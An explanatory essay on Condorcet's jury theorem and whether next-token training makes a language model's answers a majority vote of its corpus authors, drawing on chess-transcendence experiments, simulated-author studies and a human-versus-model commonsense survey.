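# Condorcet's jury theorem and language models: whether next-token training counts its authors' votes

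## The jury theorem and next-token training

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about majority votes on yes-or-no questions with one correct answer. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, then the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the result in 1785. Political theorists have since used it to defend democracy, and computer scientists use it to explain why combining the votes of many weak classifiers can produce a strong one.

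Some people also apply the theorem to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers train these models on the writing of millions of people. The argument is that a model's answer is something like the majority verdict of those writers, so it deserves the trust that the theorem justifies in large majorities. Whether this follows depends on what the theorem requires and what the training does.

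### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet wanted to know how far citizens could rely on the decisions of juries, assemblies and electorates. For a jury, a correct decision means convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent. For a legislature or an election, Condorcet took it to mean choosing the law or candidate that would best serve the common good. He began by supposing that the voters have equal insight, that they all vote in good faith, and that "none of the Voters has any influence on the voices of the others" (translated by Barnett in *The French Connection*). He knew these conditions were ideal, and later in his essay he considered unequal insight, influence and bad faith.

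The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives a modern version of the theorem, in which the event that a voter is right is called that voter's "correctness event". The theorem assumes that these events are independent, so whether one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. It also assumes that each event has the same probability *p*, the voter's competence, which is greater than one half. The probability of a correct majority then rises with the number of voters *n* (taking odd numbers only, to avoid ties) and converges to 1.

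The theorem also assumes that the question has exactly two answers, one of which is correct whatever the voters think, and that the group decides by simple majority, with one equal vote for each person. Together with independence and competence above one half, that makes four requirements.

*Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (Siscoe, 2022) works through the smallest interesting case, a jury of three in which each juror is right 60 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. The majority is also right if exactly one juror errs, which can happen in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.216 + 3 × 0.144 = 0.648, nearly five percentage points higher than for a single juror. With 25 jurors, the probability is 0.846.

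*Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin 2001) gives values for larger groups. The table combines them with the three-voter case. Its last column mirrors the first, showing results for voters who are right only 40 percent of the time.

| Number of voters | Correct majority at *p* = 0.6 | Correct majority at *p* = 0.51 | Correct majority at *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.510 | 0.400 |
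| 3 | 0.648 | 0.515 | 0.352 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.527 | 0.247 |
| 51 | 0.926 | 0.557 | 0.074 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.580 | 0.021 |
| 1,001 | nearly 1 | 0.737 | nearly 0 |

The theorem says that if each voter has any edge over chance, the majority's reliability approaches certainty as the crowd grows, but the second column shows how slow this can be. A majority of 1,001 voters at *p* = 0.51 is slightly less reliable than a majority of 11 voters at *p* = 0.6.

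### Why the majority converges on the right answer

Independent voters who each have the same probability *p* of being right behave like repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the right answer. By the law of large numbers, the share of right votes settles near *p* as the number of voters grows. If *p* is 0.6, a large group hardly ever reaches a wrong majority, because the share of right votes would have to be below 0.5.

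The share of right votes among *n* voters varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which shrinks as *n* grows, while the gap between *p* and one half stays the same. With 101 voters at *p* = 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.049 and the gap is 0.1, so the majority is wrong only if the share falls about two standard deviations below *p*, which happens about 2 percent of the time. With 1,001 voters at *p* = 0.51, the standard deviation is about 0.016 and the gap is only 0.01, so wrong majorities are common. Cutting the gap to a tenth of its size multiplies the number of voters required by roughly a hundred, so it would take a little over ten thousand voters at *p* = 0.51 to do as well as 101 voters at *p* = 0.6.

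Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020) turn this into a proof of a few lines in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. They use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its average. The chance of a wrong majority is below 4*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n*(2*p* − 1)²), which is 24/*n* at *p* = 0.6 and about 2,500/*n* at *p* = 0.51. These bounds are crude (for 101 voters at *p* = 0.6, the bound is 24 percent and the true chance is about 2 percent), but both go to zero as *n* grows, which is enough to prove convergence.

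Convergence alone does not establish that every enlargement of the group helps, since a quantity can approach 1 and still dip on the way. To address this, Shteingart and colleagues consider what two extra voters can change. The newcomers can change the result only when the existing majority leads by one vote and both of them vote against it. Take a single voter with *p* = 0.6 who gains two colleagues. The chance that the newcomers correct a wrong result is 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144, and the chance that they overturn a right one is 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is the increase from 0.600 to 0.648 in the table. For a group of any odd size, the probabilities of correcting a wrong result and overturning a right one are in the ratio of *p* to 1 − *p*, so each new pair helps as long as *p* is above one half.

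### What each requirement does

The jury theorem assumes a question with two possible answers, so everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, and the correct answer wins exactly when more than half the voters are right. With three or more answers, wrong votes may scatter among several rivals or pile up on one, so the share of right votes no longer settles which answer wins. List and Goodin extend the theorem to this case under the plurality rule, where the answer with the most votes wins even without a majority. The theorem also requires a definite question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives presidential elections as a doubtful case, since the question could be who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and nobody can call a vote correct or incorrect until someone decides which it is.

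Independence lets errors cancel. It is why we can multiply 0.6 by 0.6 in the three-juror example, and why the standard deviation shrinks as the group grows. If a thousand jurors copy the foreman, all 1,001 votes are right or wrong together, and the majority is right with probability *p*, the same as the foreman alone. Votes can also be dependent when voters don't copy one another. Two people who never meet may have read the same mistaken newspaper report. The report is then a common cause of their votes, an influence on several voters at once that makes their errors coincide. The theorem fits actual juries poorly. As Siscoe notes, jurors confer before they decide, and American criminal juries must reach unanimity.

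When votes are equal, the outcome depends on the share of voters who are right. If one member held more than half the votes, the group would be exactly as reliable as that member. Equal votes can be justified by accuracy as well as fairness. Shteingart and colleagues show that when voters are equally competent and independent, and the two answers are equally likely at the outset, no rule is more likely to pick the right answer than simple majority. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by *p*/(1 − *p*), or 1.5 at *p* = 0.6, so the answer with more votes always has the better odds. When some voters are more competent than others, the best rule gives their votes more weight.

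As the group grows, the share of right votes settles at the voters' competence, *p*. The law of large numbers holds for any *p*, but the settled share is a majority only if *p* exceeds one half. In *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) state that the majority's reliability rises towards 1 when *p* is above one half, falls towards 0 when *p* is below one half, and stays at one half for every size of group when *p* is exactly one half. If each voter is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2 percent of the time, and no jury of such voters is more reliable than one voter alone.

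One cannot tell from the votes alone which case applies. In a later article, Goodin and the philosopher David Estlund consider a large electorate that splits 60 to 40. If the theorem's other conditions hold, average competence must be about 0.6 if the majority is right and about 0.4 if it is wrong. To know whether the 60 percent are right, one needs evidence about the voters or the question beyond the count itself.

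The assumption that all voters are equally competent can be partly relaxed. Owen and colleagues prove that, with independent voters of unequal competence, the majority still converges to the right answer if average competence is above one half, and to the wrong one if it is below. In a small group, however, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when average competence is above one half. Three voters with competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52, yet their majority is right only 48 percent of the time, because the infallible voter is outvoted whenever the other two are both wrong. When competence varies, a larger group can also do worse than a smaller one. An expert who is right 90 percent of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two colleagues of competence 0.6, which gives the right answer 79 percent of the time.

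### Larger groups and infallible groups

The theorem's two conclusions are that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones and that huge groups are, for practical purposes, infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept the first and reject the second in *Jury Theorems*, a 2020 handbook chapter. They had already argued in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013) that the theorem in its basic form rests on implausible premises and leads to implausible conclusions.

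Taken literally, the second conclusion implies that a majority vote of ten million voters at *p* = 0.51 would get every yes-or-no question right, with a negligible chance of error. Few people believe this of any real electorate. Dietrich and Spiekermann blame the premises, because in realistic cases independence and competence are hardly ever justified at the same time.

In their example, an innocent defendant happens to look exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Every juror sees the same footage, and nearly every juror reaches the wrong verdict. Across all the cases they might hear, the jurors are probably competent, since evidence usually points the right way, but their errors are not independent because they cluster in the cases with misleading evidence. Within this one case, with its evidence held fixed, the jurors' remaining errors may be independent, since the shared footage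 no longer varies, but each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. Either way, one of the theorem's two premises, competence or independence, fails.

A made-up example shows how shared evidence limits a jury's reliability. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90 percent of cases, and a juror is then right with probability 0.7. In the other 10 percent the evidence misleads, and a juror is right with probability 0.3. Over all cases a juror is right 66 percent of the time. With *p* = 0.66, Condorcet's theorem implies that a large enough jury is almost infallible. But here a jury of three is right about 73 percent of the time, a jury of 101 about 90 percent, and a jury of a million does no better than that, because the extra jurors add interpretations of the evidence but no new evidence. In later theorems that allow for shared circumstances, reliability also grows with the number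 of jurors but levels off at a ceiling set by how often those circumstances favour the truth.

Anyone applying the theorem to another kind of crowd should therefore say which conclusion they mean. The claim that many people usually judge better than one is modest and has decent support. Even the theorem's defenders have given up the stronger claim that a large enough group cannot be wrong, except in special cases where each new voter brings new, independent evidence.

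### What developers train a language model to do

A language model is trained on a corpus, a very large body of text that includes web pages, books, news articles, forum posts, scientific papers and computer code. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take several. A large model's corpus contains trillions of tokens. The training procedure keeps no record of authors and treats an author's name, where it appears, like any other text.

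The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes a context, meaning the text before some point in the corpus, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Software then scores this prediction against the token that did come next. The score, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01, so it is large when the model gives very little probability to what the author wrote. An automatic procedure then shifts the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Next-token training repeats this across the corpus until the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow.

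Nothing in this procedure checks whether the text is true. If a web page names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model gets a lower loss on that page by giving "Sydney" a high probability, and the same holds for "Canberra" on a page that names Canberra. Suppose a hundred passages have identical contexts, and sixty continue with "Canberra" and forty with "Sydney". The model's average loss on them is lowest when it gives the two names probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Giving "Canberra" 0.9 would lower the loss on the sixty passages but raise it by more on the other forty. Contexts in a real corpus seldom match exactly, and a trained model's output depends on what it has learned from many passages that are only loosely alike.

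A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, but it may also produce more questions, since questions often come in lists. Developers then usually add post-training, which draws on chosen examples of good answers, human ratings of the model's output, or automatic checks such as running code to see whether it works. The chatbots that most people use have had post-training. This complicates any test of the jury argument, because a chatbot's correct answer may be partly due to the raters or the checks, as well as to the people who wrote the corpus. Testing a base model shows more clearly what the corpus alone contributes.

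Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model's output favours its most probable continuations. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and a program picks one. At a temperature of 1, the program draws at random according to those probabilities, so if the model gives "Canberra" 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, the program picks "Canberra" about six times in ten. Lower temperatures make the most probable token more likely to be picked. In this example, the chance of "Canberra" rises to 0.69 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.98 at a temperature of 0.1, and at temperatures near zero the program picks it almost every time.

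An election also turns a 60 to 40 split into a single winner, and the jury theorem also gives a figure of 0.98 for 101 voters at *p* = 0.6. In the theorem, this is the probability that the winning answer is true, and it is that high because 101 people judged the matter independently. At low temperature, 0.98 is the probability that the program prints the favoured answer again, and it would be just as high for "Sydney" if "Sydney" had the lead.

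The case for trusting a language model on Condorcet's grounds needs more than a resemblance between training and voting. The theorem is about people who each answer the same two-option question once, are right more often than wrong, and make their mistakes independently. Next-token training uses text from authors who may have written ten words on a subject or ten million, often copied from each other, and mostly weren't answering a question. It remains open whether such a corpus can be treated as an electorate and the model's answer as its verdict.

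## The view that a model takes a majority vote of its authors

In 2024, Owain Evans, who researches truthfulness in language models, described how a model's answer might come from something like a vote, though he called parts of his account speculative. It concerns answers that a model gives immediately, without first writing out any reasoning. For example, a chatbot asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is false answers "no" without working through the proof. Evans thinks it does so because people have written, on Wikipedia and in similar places, that the theorem is true, and training gave those texts a strong influence on the model's output.

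His simplified picture, adapted from a suggestion by Andrew Trask, treats the model as if it had memorised its whole corpus. Every passage that resembles the question votes for the answer that follows it, and closer resemblance gives its vote more weight. Post-training then adds weight to the kinds of passage that led to truthful answers. Suppose three forum posts name Sydney as the capital of Australia and one encyclopedia entry names Canberra. If the encyclopedia entry has five times the weight of each post, Canberra wins five to three. With many passages, scattered mistakes tend to cancel out or be outvoted.

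These unequal votes depart from Condorcet's theorem, but not necessarily for the worse. When voters differ in competence, the best rule gives more weight to the more competent, and a model that favoured reliable sources would roughly follow that rule. However, an author's weight also depends on how much they wrote in similar contexts, and prolific authors may not be competent.

Evans compares the result with averaged forecasts, prediction markets and PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links to them. These methods outperform non-experts on almost any subject but sometimes do worse than experts, and they usually fail when everyone shares the same bias. He rejects the description of language models as parrots because they combine the answers of many people rather than repeating one person's.

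The design of DeepMind's language model RETRO comes close to this view. RETRO searches a large collection of text for the passages most similar to its context and uses them to make its prediction. It predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with one twenty-fifth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which suggests that retrieving similar passages is an efficient way to predict text. But RETRO does more than count votes, because it can also combine and reason about the passages it retrieves.

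Evans himself says that the voting picture is inaccurate. A vote among passages can only return an answer that some passage contains, yet models can solve elementary mathematics problems that appear nowhere in their corpus. A model can also do a little reasoning internally. It can work out whether President Eisenhower was born before George Orwell by comparing their birth dates, even if nobody has ever compared the two men, although GPT-4 struggled when the dates were close. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning is more likely to determine the answer. Many newer models do this by default, so the voting picture describes less of models' output than it did in 2024.

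### Averaging the experts

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) formalize the voting idea in *Transcendence*. They ask when a model can outperform every person it learned from. Their set-up has *k* experts, such as chess players choosing moves or people answering questions. Given an input *x*, expert *i* gives the output *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*). Each training example records the output of one expert chosen at random.

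As with Canberra and Sydney, the model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Given unlimited data and the capacity to fit any pattern, training therefore produces the average of the experts:

*f*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) × [*f*₁(*y* | *x*) + *f*₂(*y* | *x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y* | *x*)]

The factor 1/*k* gives every expert an equal vote. Zhang and colleagues assume this equality by supposing that each expert is equally likely to supply each example, and do not derive it from the training procedure. They list this among their simplifying assumptions and leave other weightings to future work. Their theorems therefore describe a model whose authors have equal votes, and give no reason to think that the people who wrote a real corpus do.

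Their first proposition is that a model which samples from this average never does better than the best expert. If each output is scored, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. If three experts are right 60, 70 and 80 percent of the time, the model is right 70 percent of the time.

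### One random author or the whole crowd

Sampling at a temperature of 1 amounts to picking an expert at random and giving that expert's answer. Voting theorists call the corresponding election rule "random dictator". It adopts the first choice of a randomly picked voter, so each option wins with a probability equal to its share of first choices (*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, 2026).

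Following one randomly chosen voter is no more reliable in a larger crowd. If every voter is right with probability 0.6, so is a randomly chosen one, whether there are three voters or a thousand. The gain in Condorcet's theorem comes from counting all the votes before giving an answer.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a question about the shape of the Earth. Suppose 80 percent of people answer that it is round, 10 percent that it is flat, and 10 percent that they are unsure. A model that samples answers in these proportions will output "flat" in about one conversation in ten. If the most probable answer is true, the model would be right most often by always giving that answer. Wagner and Abend add that the proportions in a corpus may not match what people believe, since people write more about unusual things and some groups write more than others.

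Zhang and colleagues' second proposition is that sampling beats the best expert below some temperature if and only if always giving the most probable answer would. At temperatures near zero, the model nearly always gives the answer with the largest share of the experts' combined probability. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but with more than two possible answers it is the plurality rule.

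This vote differs from a jury's in that the mathematics assumes unlimited data, as if each expert had answered each question over and over. If jurors with competences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 vote once, independently, on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right about 79 percent of the time. If these are instead the experts' probabilities of answering each question correctly, the right answer has an average probability of 0.7 on every question, and a model at near-zero temperature is almost always right. Repetition removes the effect of random slips, but it does not help when an expert always makes the same mistake on a question.

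One expert can therefore be enough, as their third proposition shows. An expert might guess at random among ten answers 90 percent of the time and give the right answer otherwise. This expert gives the right answer with probability 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 and each wrong answer with probability 0.09. Because the mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, the right answer is still the most common, and a model at a low enough temperature gives it nearly every time.

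The fourth proposition covers experts who know different things. Suppose five experts each know a different fifth of the questions and guess at random among ten answers on the rest. Each expert is right 28 percent of the time. On any question, one expert knows the answer and the other four guess, so the right answer has a probability of 0.28 and each wrong one has 0.08. Low temperature again makes the right answer nearly certain. The four experts' guesses don't change which answer is most likely, because they are spread evenly over all ten.

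Proposition 2 shows that a model at low temperature will outperform the best expert if the most common answer is better than the best expert's. It does not establish that the most common answer is better. That depends on how the experts err, which is the subject of a jury theorem's premises. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls the mechanism "skill denoising" and lists three conditions for it: all experts face the same distribution of inputs, the test uses inputs that could have occurred in training, and the experts' errors are uncorrelated.

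### Chess players with a rating limit

Chess suits a test of this theory because ratings measure each player's strength. Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion human games played on Lichess, a free chess website, between January and October 2023. For each model, they kept only games by players rated no higher than a fixed limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. They then trained 50-million-parameter transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict written records of these games. They did not give the models a board, a list of the rules or the players' ratings.

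Zhang and colleagues then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of around 1500. A player rated 1500 would normally expect to take more than 90 percent of the points against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, none of the models exceeded the highest rating in its training data, as Proposition 1 predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

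Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to the way weak players err. A weak player often plays reasonable moves until a serious blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the good move remains the most common one, and low temperature removes the blunders. To check this, they examined games played by the model limited to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to 40.0 percent, averaged over positions. The gain came mostly from a few positions, where it could exceed five percentage points. The model's move also matched Stockfish's first choice in 30 percent of cases, up from 23 percent.

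A later model of human chess fits this explanation. *Otter* (2026) reports that a network trained to predict the moves of players at each level systematically underpredicts blunders. Its top prediction is usually a sensible move even when the player made a major error. We would expect this if each particular blunder is rare, though the finding is about predicting moves, not winning games.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model gained nothing because its games were less diverse. They took positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games and measured how widely the players' moves varied. Moves varied most among players rated up to 1000, less with a limit of 1300, and least with a limit of 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000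 who makes random mistakes. Stronger players may share gaps in understanding, and a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of them make.

The diversity result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because there are only three rating limits and they differ in more than diversity. The measurement also leaves out most of the middle of the game. By about move 15, a typical position has occurred only once, so only one person has "voted" on it, and any larger vote must combine moves from positions that the model treats as similar. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's internal representations reflect which side is ahead, which makes such pooling plausible. The model may still play well in these positions because it has learned something general about chess, and not because other players' votes outnumber the blunders.

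They also tested language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. This shows that a model's most probable answer tends to be better than a random draw from its probabilities. Unlike the chess experiment, this test does not compare the model with the people who wrote its corpus. Overall, Zhang and colleagues claim to have evidence that low temperature removes errors, but none that it produces solutions a human expert could not have found.

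### Simulated authors with known opinions

Nobody has recorded the opinions of the people behind a real corpus, so it is hard to compare a model's output with a count of their votes. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, avoided this problem by simulating the authors. Each author ranked some or all of 200 items, which we can think of as tennis players ordered by height. An author might hold that player 2 is taller than player 1 and player 1 is taller than player 9, and therefore that player 2 is taller than player 9. The authors never contradicted themselves, but they disagreed with each other and had no opinion about players missing from their own rankings.

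Betz and Richardson created 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. The members of each society contributed equally to a corpus of 101,000 texts, written in an artificial language that could only express comparisons between players. The authors wrote only what they believed. In some societies they could express all their opinions, and in others they could only compare players who were close in their ranking. Betz and Richardson trained a new model on each corpus. They then hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in a sentence and recorded the probability the model gave each word.

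They compared this probability with the "vote ratio", which is the average of all authors' scores. An author scores 1 if they believe the sentence and can express that belief, 0 if they can express the opposite belief, and 0.5 otherwise. If three of five authors agree with a sentence, one disagrees and one has no opinion, the ratio is (3 + 0 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7.

When more than two thirds of a society's authors could express an opinion on a sentence, the model's probability was close to the vote ratio, with a root-mean-square difference of 10 to 15 percentage points. When at most a third could, the difference was 23 to 44 points. Most models were also overconfident, with probabilities nearer to 0 or 1 than the vote ratios. Betz and Richardson conclude that models trained on an unbiased corpus form beliefs roughly by "one author, one vote", especially if few authors withhold judgment.

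This is good evidence that training can turn the balance of opinion in a corpus into a model's probabilities. But the experiment cannot show that the model counts authors. Because every author contributed equally and was equally likely to write about any opinion they could express, counting sentences gives nearly the same result as counting authors. If one author had written half of a corpus, the two counts would have differed. Betz and Richardson themselves hypothesized that a model's confidence in a sentence would follow how often the corpus presents it as true.

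The models' training also differed somewhat from next-token training, since they learned partly by filling in hidden words. There was no true order of heights, so the experiment tests whether models reflect the authors' votes, but not whether those votes lead to the truth.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether training does anything beyond reproducing frequencies. Krestnikov built corpora in which each mathematics problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so the vote was tied. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution as much probability as all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce, combined.

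With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent, and smaller models showed no preference for it. In another of Krestnikov's main conditions, the wrong solutions all came from one consistent false rule (coherent errors). The correct solution then received between 43.5 and 48.8 percent at every model size, and most of the shortfall from 50 came from the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. The voting view predicts the result for coherent errors well, but the 59 percent is harder to explain as a vote because the votes were equal. Krestnikov's paper is a single-author preprint about small models and artificial problems, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to large language models.

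### When majority verdicts contradict each other

Condorcet's theorem concerns one question at a time. If a group votes on several connected questions, its majority verdicts can contradict each other even though every member is consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give an example in which three experts consider whether greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration in 2050, whether the Arctic Ocean will be free of ice if they do, and whether it will in fact be free of ice.

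| | Gases exceed the level | If they do, the ocean is ice-free | The ocean is ice-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Expert 2 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Expert 3 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Each expert's judgments are consistent. Expert 2 expects the high concentration but doubts that it would melt the ice, while expert 3 accepts that it would melt the ice but doubts that the concentration will be that high. But the majority's judgments are inconsistent, because two of the three experts accept the first proposition, two accept the second, and two reject the conclusion that follows from them.

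A model that gave each proposition a probability equal to its vote share would have the same problem. If asked the three questions separately at a temperature of 1, it would give the majority's contradictory answers with probability (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. At a temperature near zero, it would give them almost every time. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a model more accurate on each question while making its answers contradict each other more often.

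Such contradictions matter to the argument from Condorcet because a contradictory set must contain at least one false verdict, even if we cannot tell which. If a majority were right on each of three questions 98 percent of the time, at least one verdict would be wrong in at most 6 percent of cases, so contradictions could not be more common than that.

Betz and Richardson looked for the dilemma in their simulated societies. If player 1 is taller than player 2, and player 2 is taller than player 3, then player 1 must be taller than player 3. They counted a violation when the probabilities a model gave to three comparisons that cannot all be true were together too high. Some models violated as many as one in five of these constraints, although no author violated any. The models' violation rates had a correlation of 0.54 with those of the vote ratios. Betz and Richardson attribute the contradictions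 to counting votes sentence by sentence, because they see no other explanation. A correlation of this size leaves room for other causes, such as imperfect learning.

Betz and Richardson saw similar contradictions in models trained on ordinary text. One model placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Many authors are unlikely to disagree about where Warsaw is, and Betz and Richardson leave open how far voting explains such cases. They also found that a model could reduce its contradictions by training on texts it had generated, in which it inferred the consequences of what it already treated as true. In one group of societies, the violation rate fell from about 15 percent to less than 4 percent. After this training, a model's outputs no longer simply reflect its authors' votes.

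### Comparing models with a real crowd

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) compared the opinions of 2,046 people with the answers of 35 language models. They recruited the people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person rated 50 of 4,407 statements, which ranged from plain facts to proverbs, so each statement had about 23 raters on average. For each statement, the researchers asked people and models whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most others would.

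Each model first took the survey as one more respondent, answering "yes" or "no" according to which it gave the higher probability. A respondent's score depended on how often they agreed with the human majority and how often they correctly predicted it. Someone who always gave the majority's answer, both as their own and as their prediction, would get a perfect score. A model that took a majority vote of people like these should therefore have scored near the top. But the best model scored higher than 64.5 percent of the human participants, and 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median.

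Nguyen and colleagues then treated each model as an aggregator of opinion. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.9, they took that to mean 90 percent of a simulated population would answer "yes". This interpretation assumes that a model is more likely to accept a statement if people endorse it more often in the training data. They scored each statement by combining how close a population was to unanimity with how well its members predicted the majority view. When 22 people were asked whether experience is imperative to run a country, 19 agreed and 21 expected others to agree, for a score of 83 percent. GPT-3.5's simulated population scored 60 percent, because 95 percent agreed but only 40 percent expected others to.

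Across all statements, the scores from the three best models correlated at 0.41 to 0.43 with the human scores. When Nguyen and colleagues split the human participants into random halves, the two halves' scores correlated at 0.60, so even the best models fell well short of what a sample of people could achieve. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.13, lower than the 0.33 of the older GPT-3.5. A statistical combination of all 35 models explained 36 percent of the variation in human scores, compared with at most 17 percent for any single model.

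In these results, models' probabilities are related to popular opinion, but much more weakly than if the models counted votes faithfully. Post-training probably accounts for part of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues found that many models gave "yes" or "no" a probability close to 1 even where people were divided, and they suspect that post-training pushed the models towards single, highly rated answers. They acknowledge that no theory yet supports the assumption that a model's confidence matches how common a belief is among the people who wrote its corpus. Those people did not take the survey, so even a model that counted its authors' votes perfectly might have disagreed with the participants.

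## The view that next-token training counts no votes

One possible reason that models' probabilities match popular opinion only weakly is that training counts pieces of text rather than people's opinions. Some people write thousands of pieces and others write none, so the most common view in the text can differ from the view that would win a vote.

As an objection to the jury argument, this runs as follows:

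1. Condorcet's theorem applies to a group's answer only if each member casts one equal vote for one of two answers to the same question.
2. Next-token training lowers a model's loss as its probabilities come closer to the frequencies with which tokens follow each context in the corpus.
3. These frequencies count passages of text. One author may have written none of the relevant passages, another author one, and a third author thousands.
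4. Next-token training therefore does not give each author one equal vote.
5. So Condorcet's theorem gives no reason, by itself, to trust a model's answer because many people wrote its corpus.

Premise 1 restates two of the theorem's requirements. Premise 2 needs a derivation, and premise 3 follows from premise 2 and the fact that people write different amounts. The conclusion is narrow, since a model's answers could still be reliable for some other reason. A defender of the jury argument could also use a theorem that allows unequal votes, but would then need evidence about whose votes count for more.

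This version of the argument combines Condorcet's theorem with the mathematics of the training objective, and other writers have made parts of it for other purposes. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (August 2024), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen described writing as a way of voting on what future AI will be like, in a currency of "tokens it has to predict". Branwen meant this as a reason to write more, and wasn't discussing whether the result of such a vote would be true. Scott Alexander describes a similar idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*. If an AI took a weighted average of all the religious opinions in its corpus, he writes, his own essay on atheism would have almost no effect, while a few people might gain influence by publishing 5,000 novels each. He offers this as a hypothetical, and expects companies' later training to matter more on such a sensitive subject.

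### How much weight each author gets

The loss over a whole corpus is a sum of negative logarithms, with one term for each token. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, sorts this sum by collecting all the terms that share a context. Suppose a context *c* occurs *N*(*c*) times, and the token *y* follows it *n*(*c*, *y*) times. If *q*(*y* | *c*) is the probability that the model gives to *y* after *c*, this context's part of the sum is

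−[*n*(*c*, *y*₁) log *q*(*y*₁ | *c*) + *n*(*c*, *y*₂) log *q*(*y*₂ | *c*) + …]

with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. Thrampoulidis then splits the average loss into two quantities. The entropy is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows exactly how often each token follows each context, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from those frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. The loss is therefore lowest when

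*q*(*y* | *c*) = *n*(*c*, *y*)/*N*(*c*)

Of the hundred passages, sixty continue with "Canberra" and forty with "Sydney". Their entropy is 0.673 per passage, which is also the average loss of a model that gives the two names probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.984. The difference of 0.311 is the divergence.

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) defines the frequency by the same ratio of counts. Neither paper discusses authors, but we can bring them in by sorting the counts once more. Suppose author *i* wrote *N*ᵢ(*c*) of the occurrences of the context, and continued a fraction *f*ᵢ(*y* | *c*) of them with *y*. Then the best prediction is

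*q*(*y* | *c*) = *w*₁(*c*) *f*₁(*y* | *c*) + *w*₂(*c*) *f*₂(*y* | *c*) + … + *w*ₖ(*c*) *f*ₖ(*y* | *c*), where *w*ᵢ(*c*) = *N*ᵢ(*c*)/*N*(*c*)

The author weight *w*ᵢ(*c*) is the share of the context's occurrences that author *i* wrote. Suppose a context occurs ten times. Anna wrote six of the occurrences and continued four with "Canberra" and two with "Sydney". Ben wrote the other four and always continued with "Sydney". The best probability for "Canberra" is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.4. The average of experts that Zhang and colleagues use is the special case in which everyone wrote the context equally often and every weight is 1/*k*.

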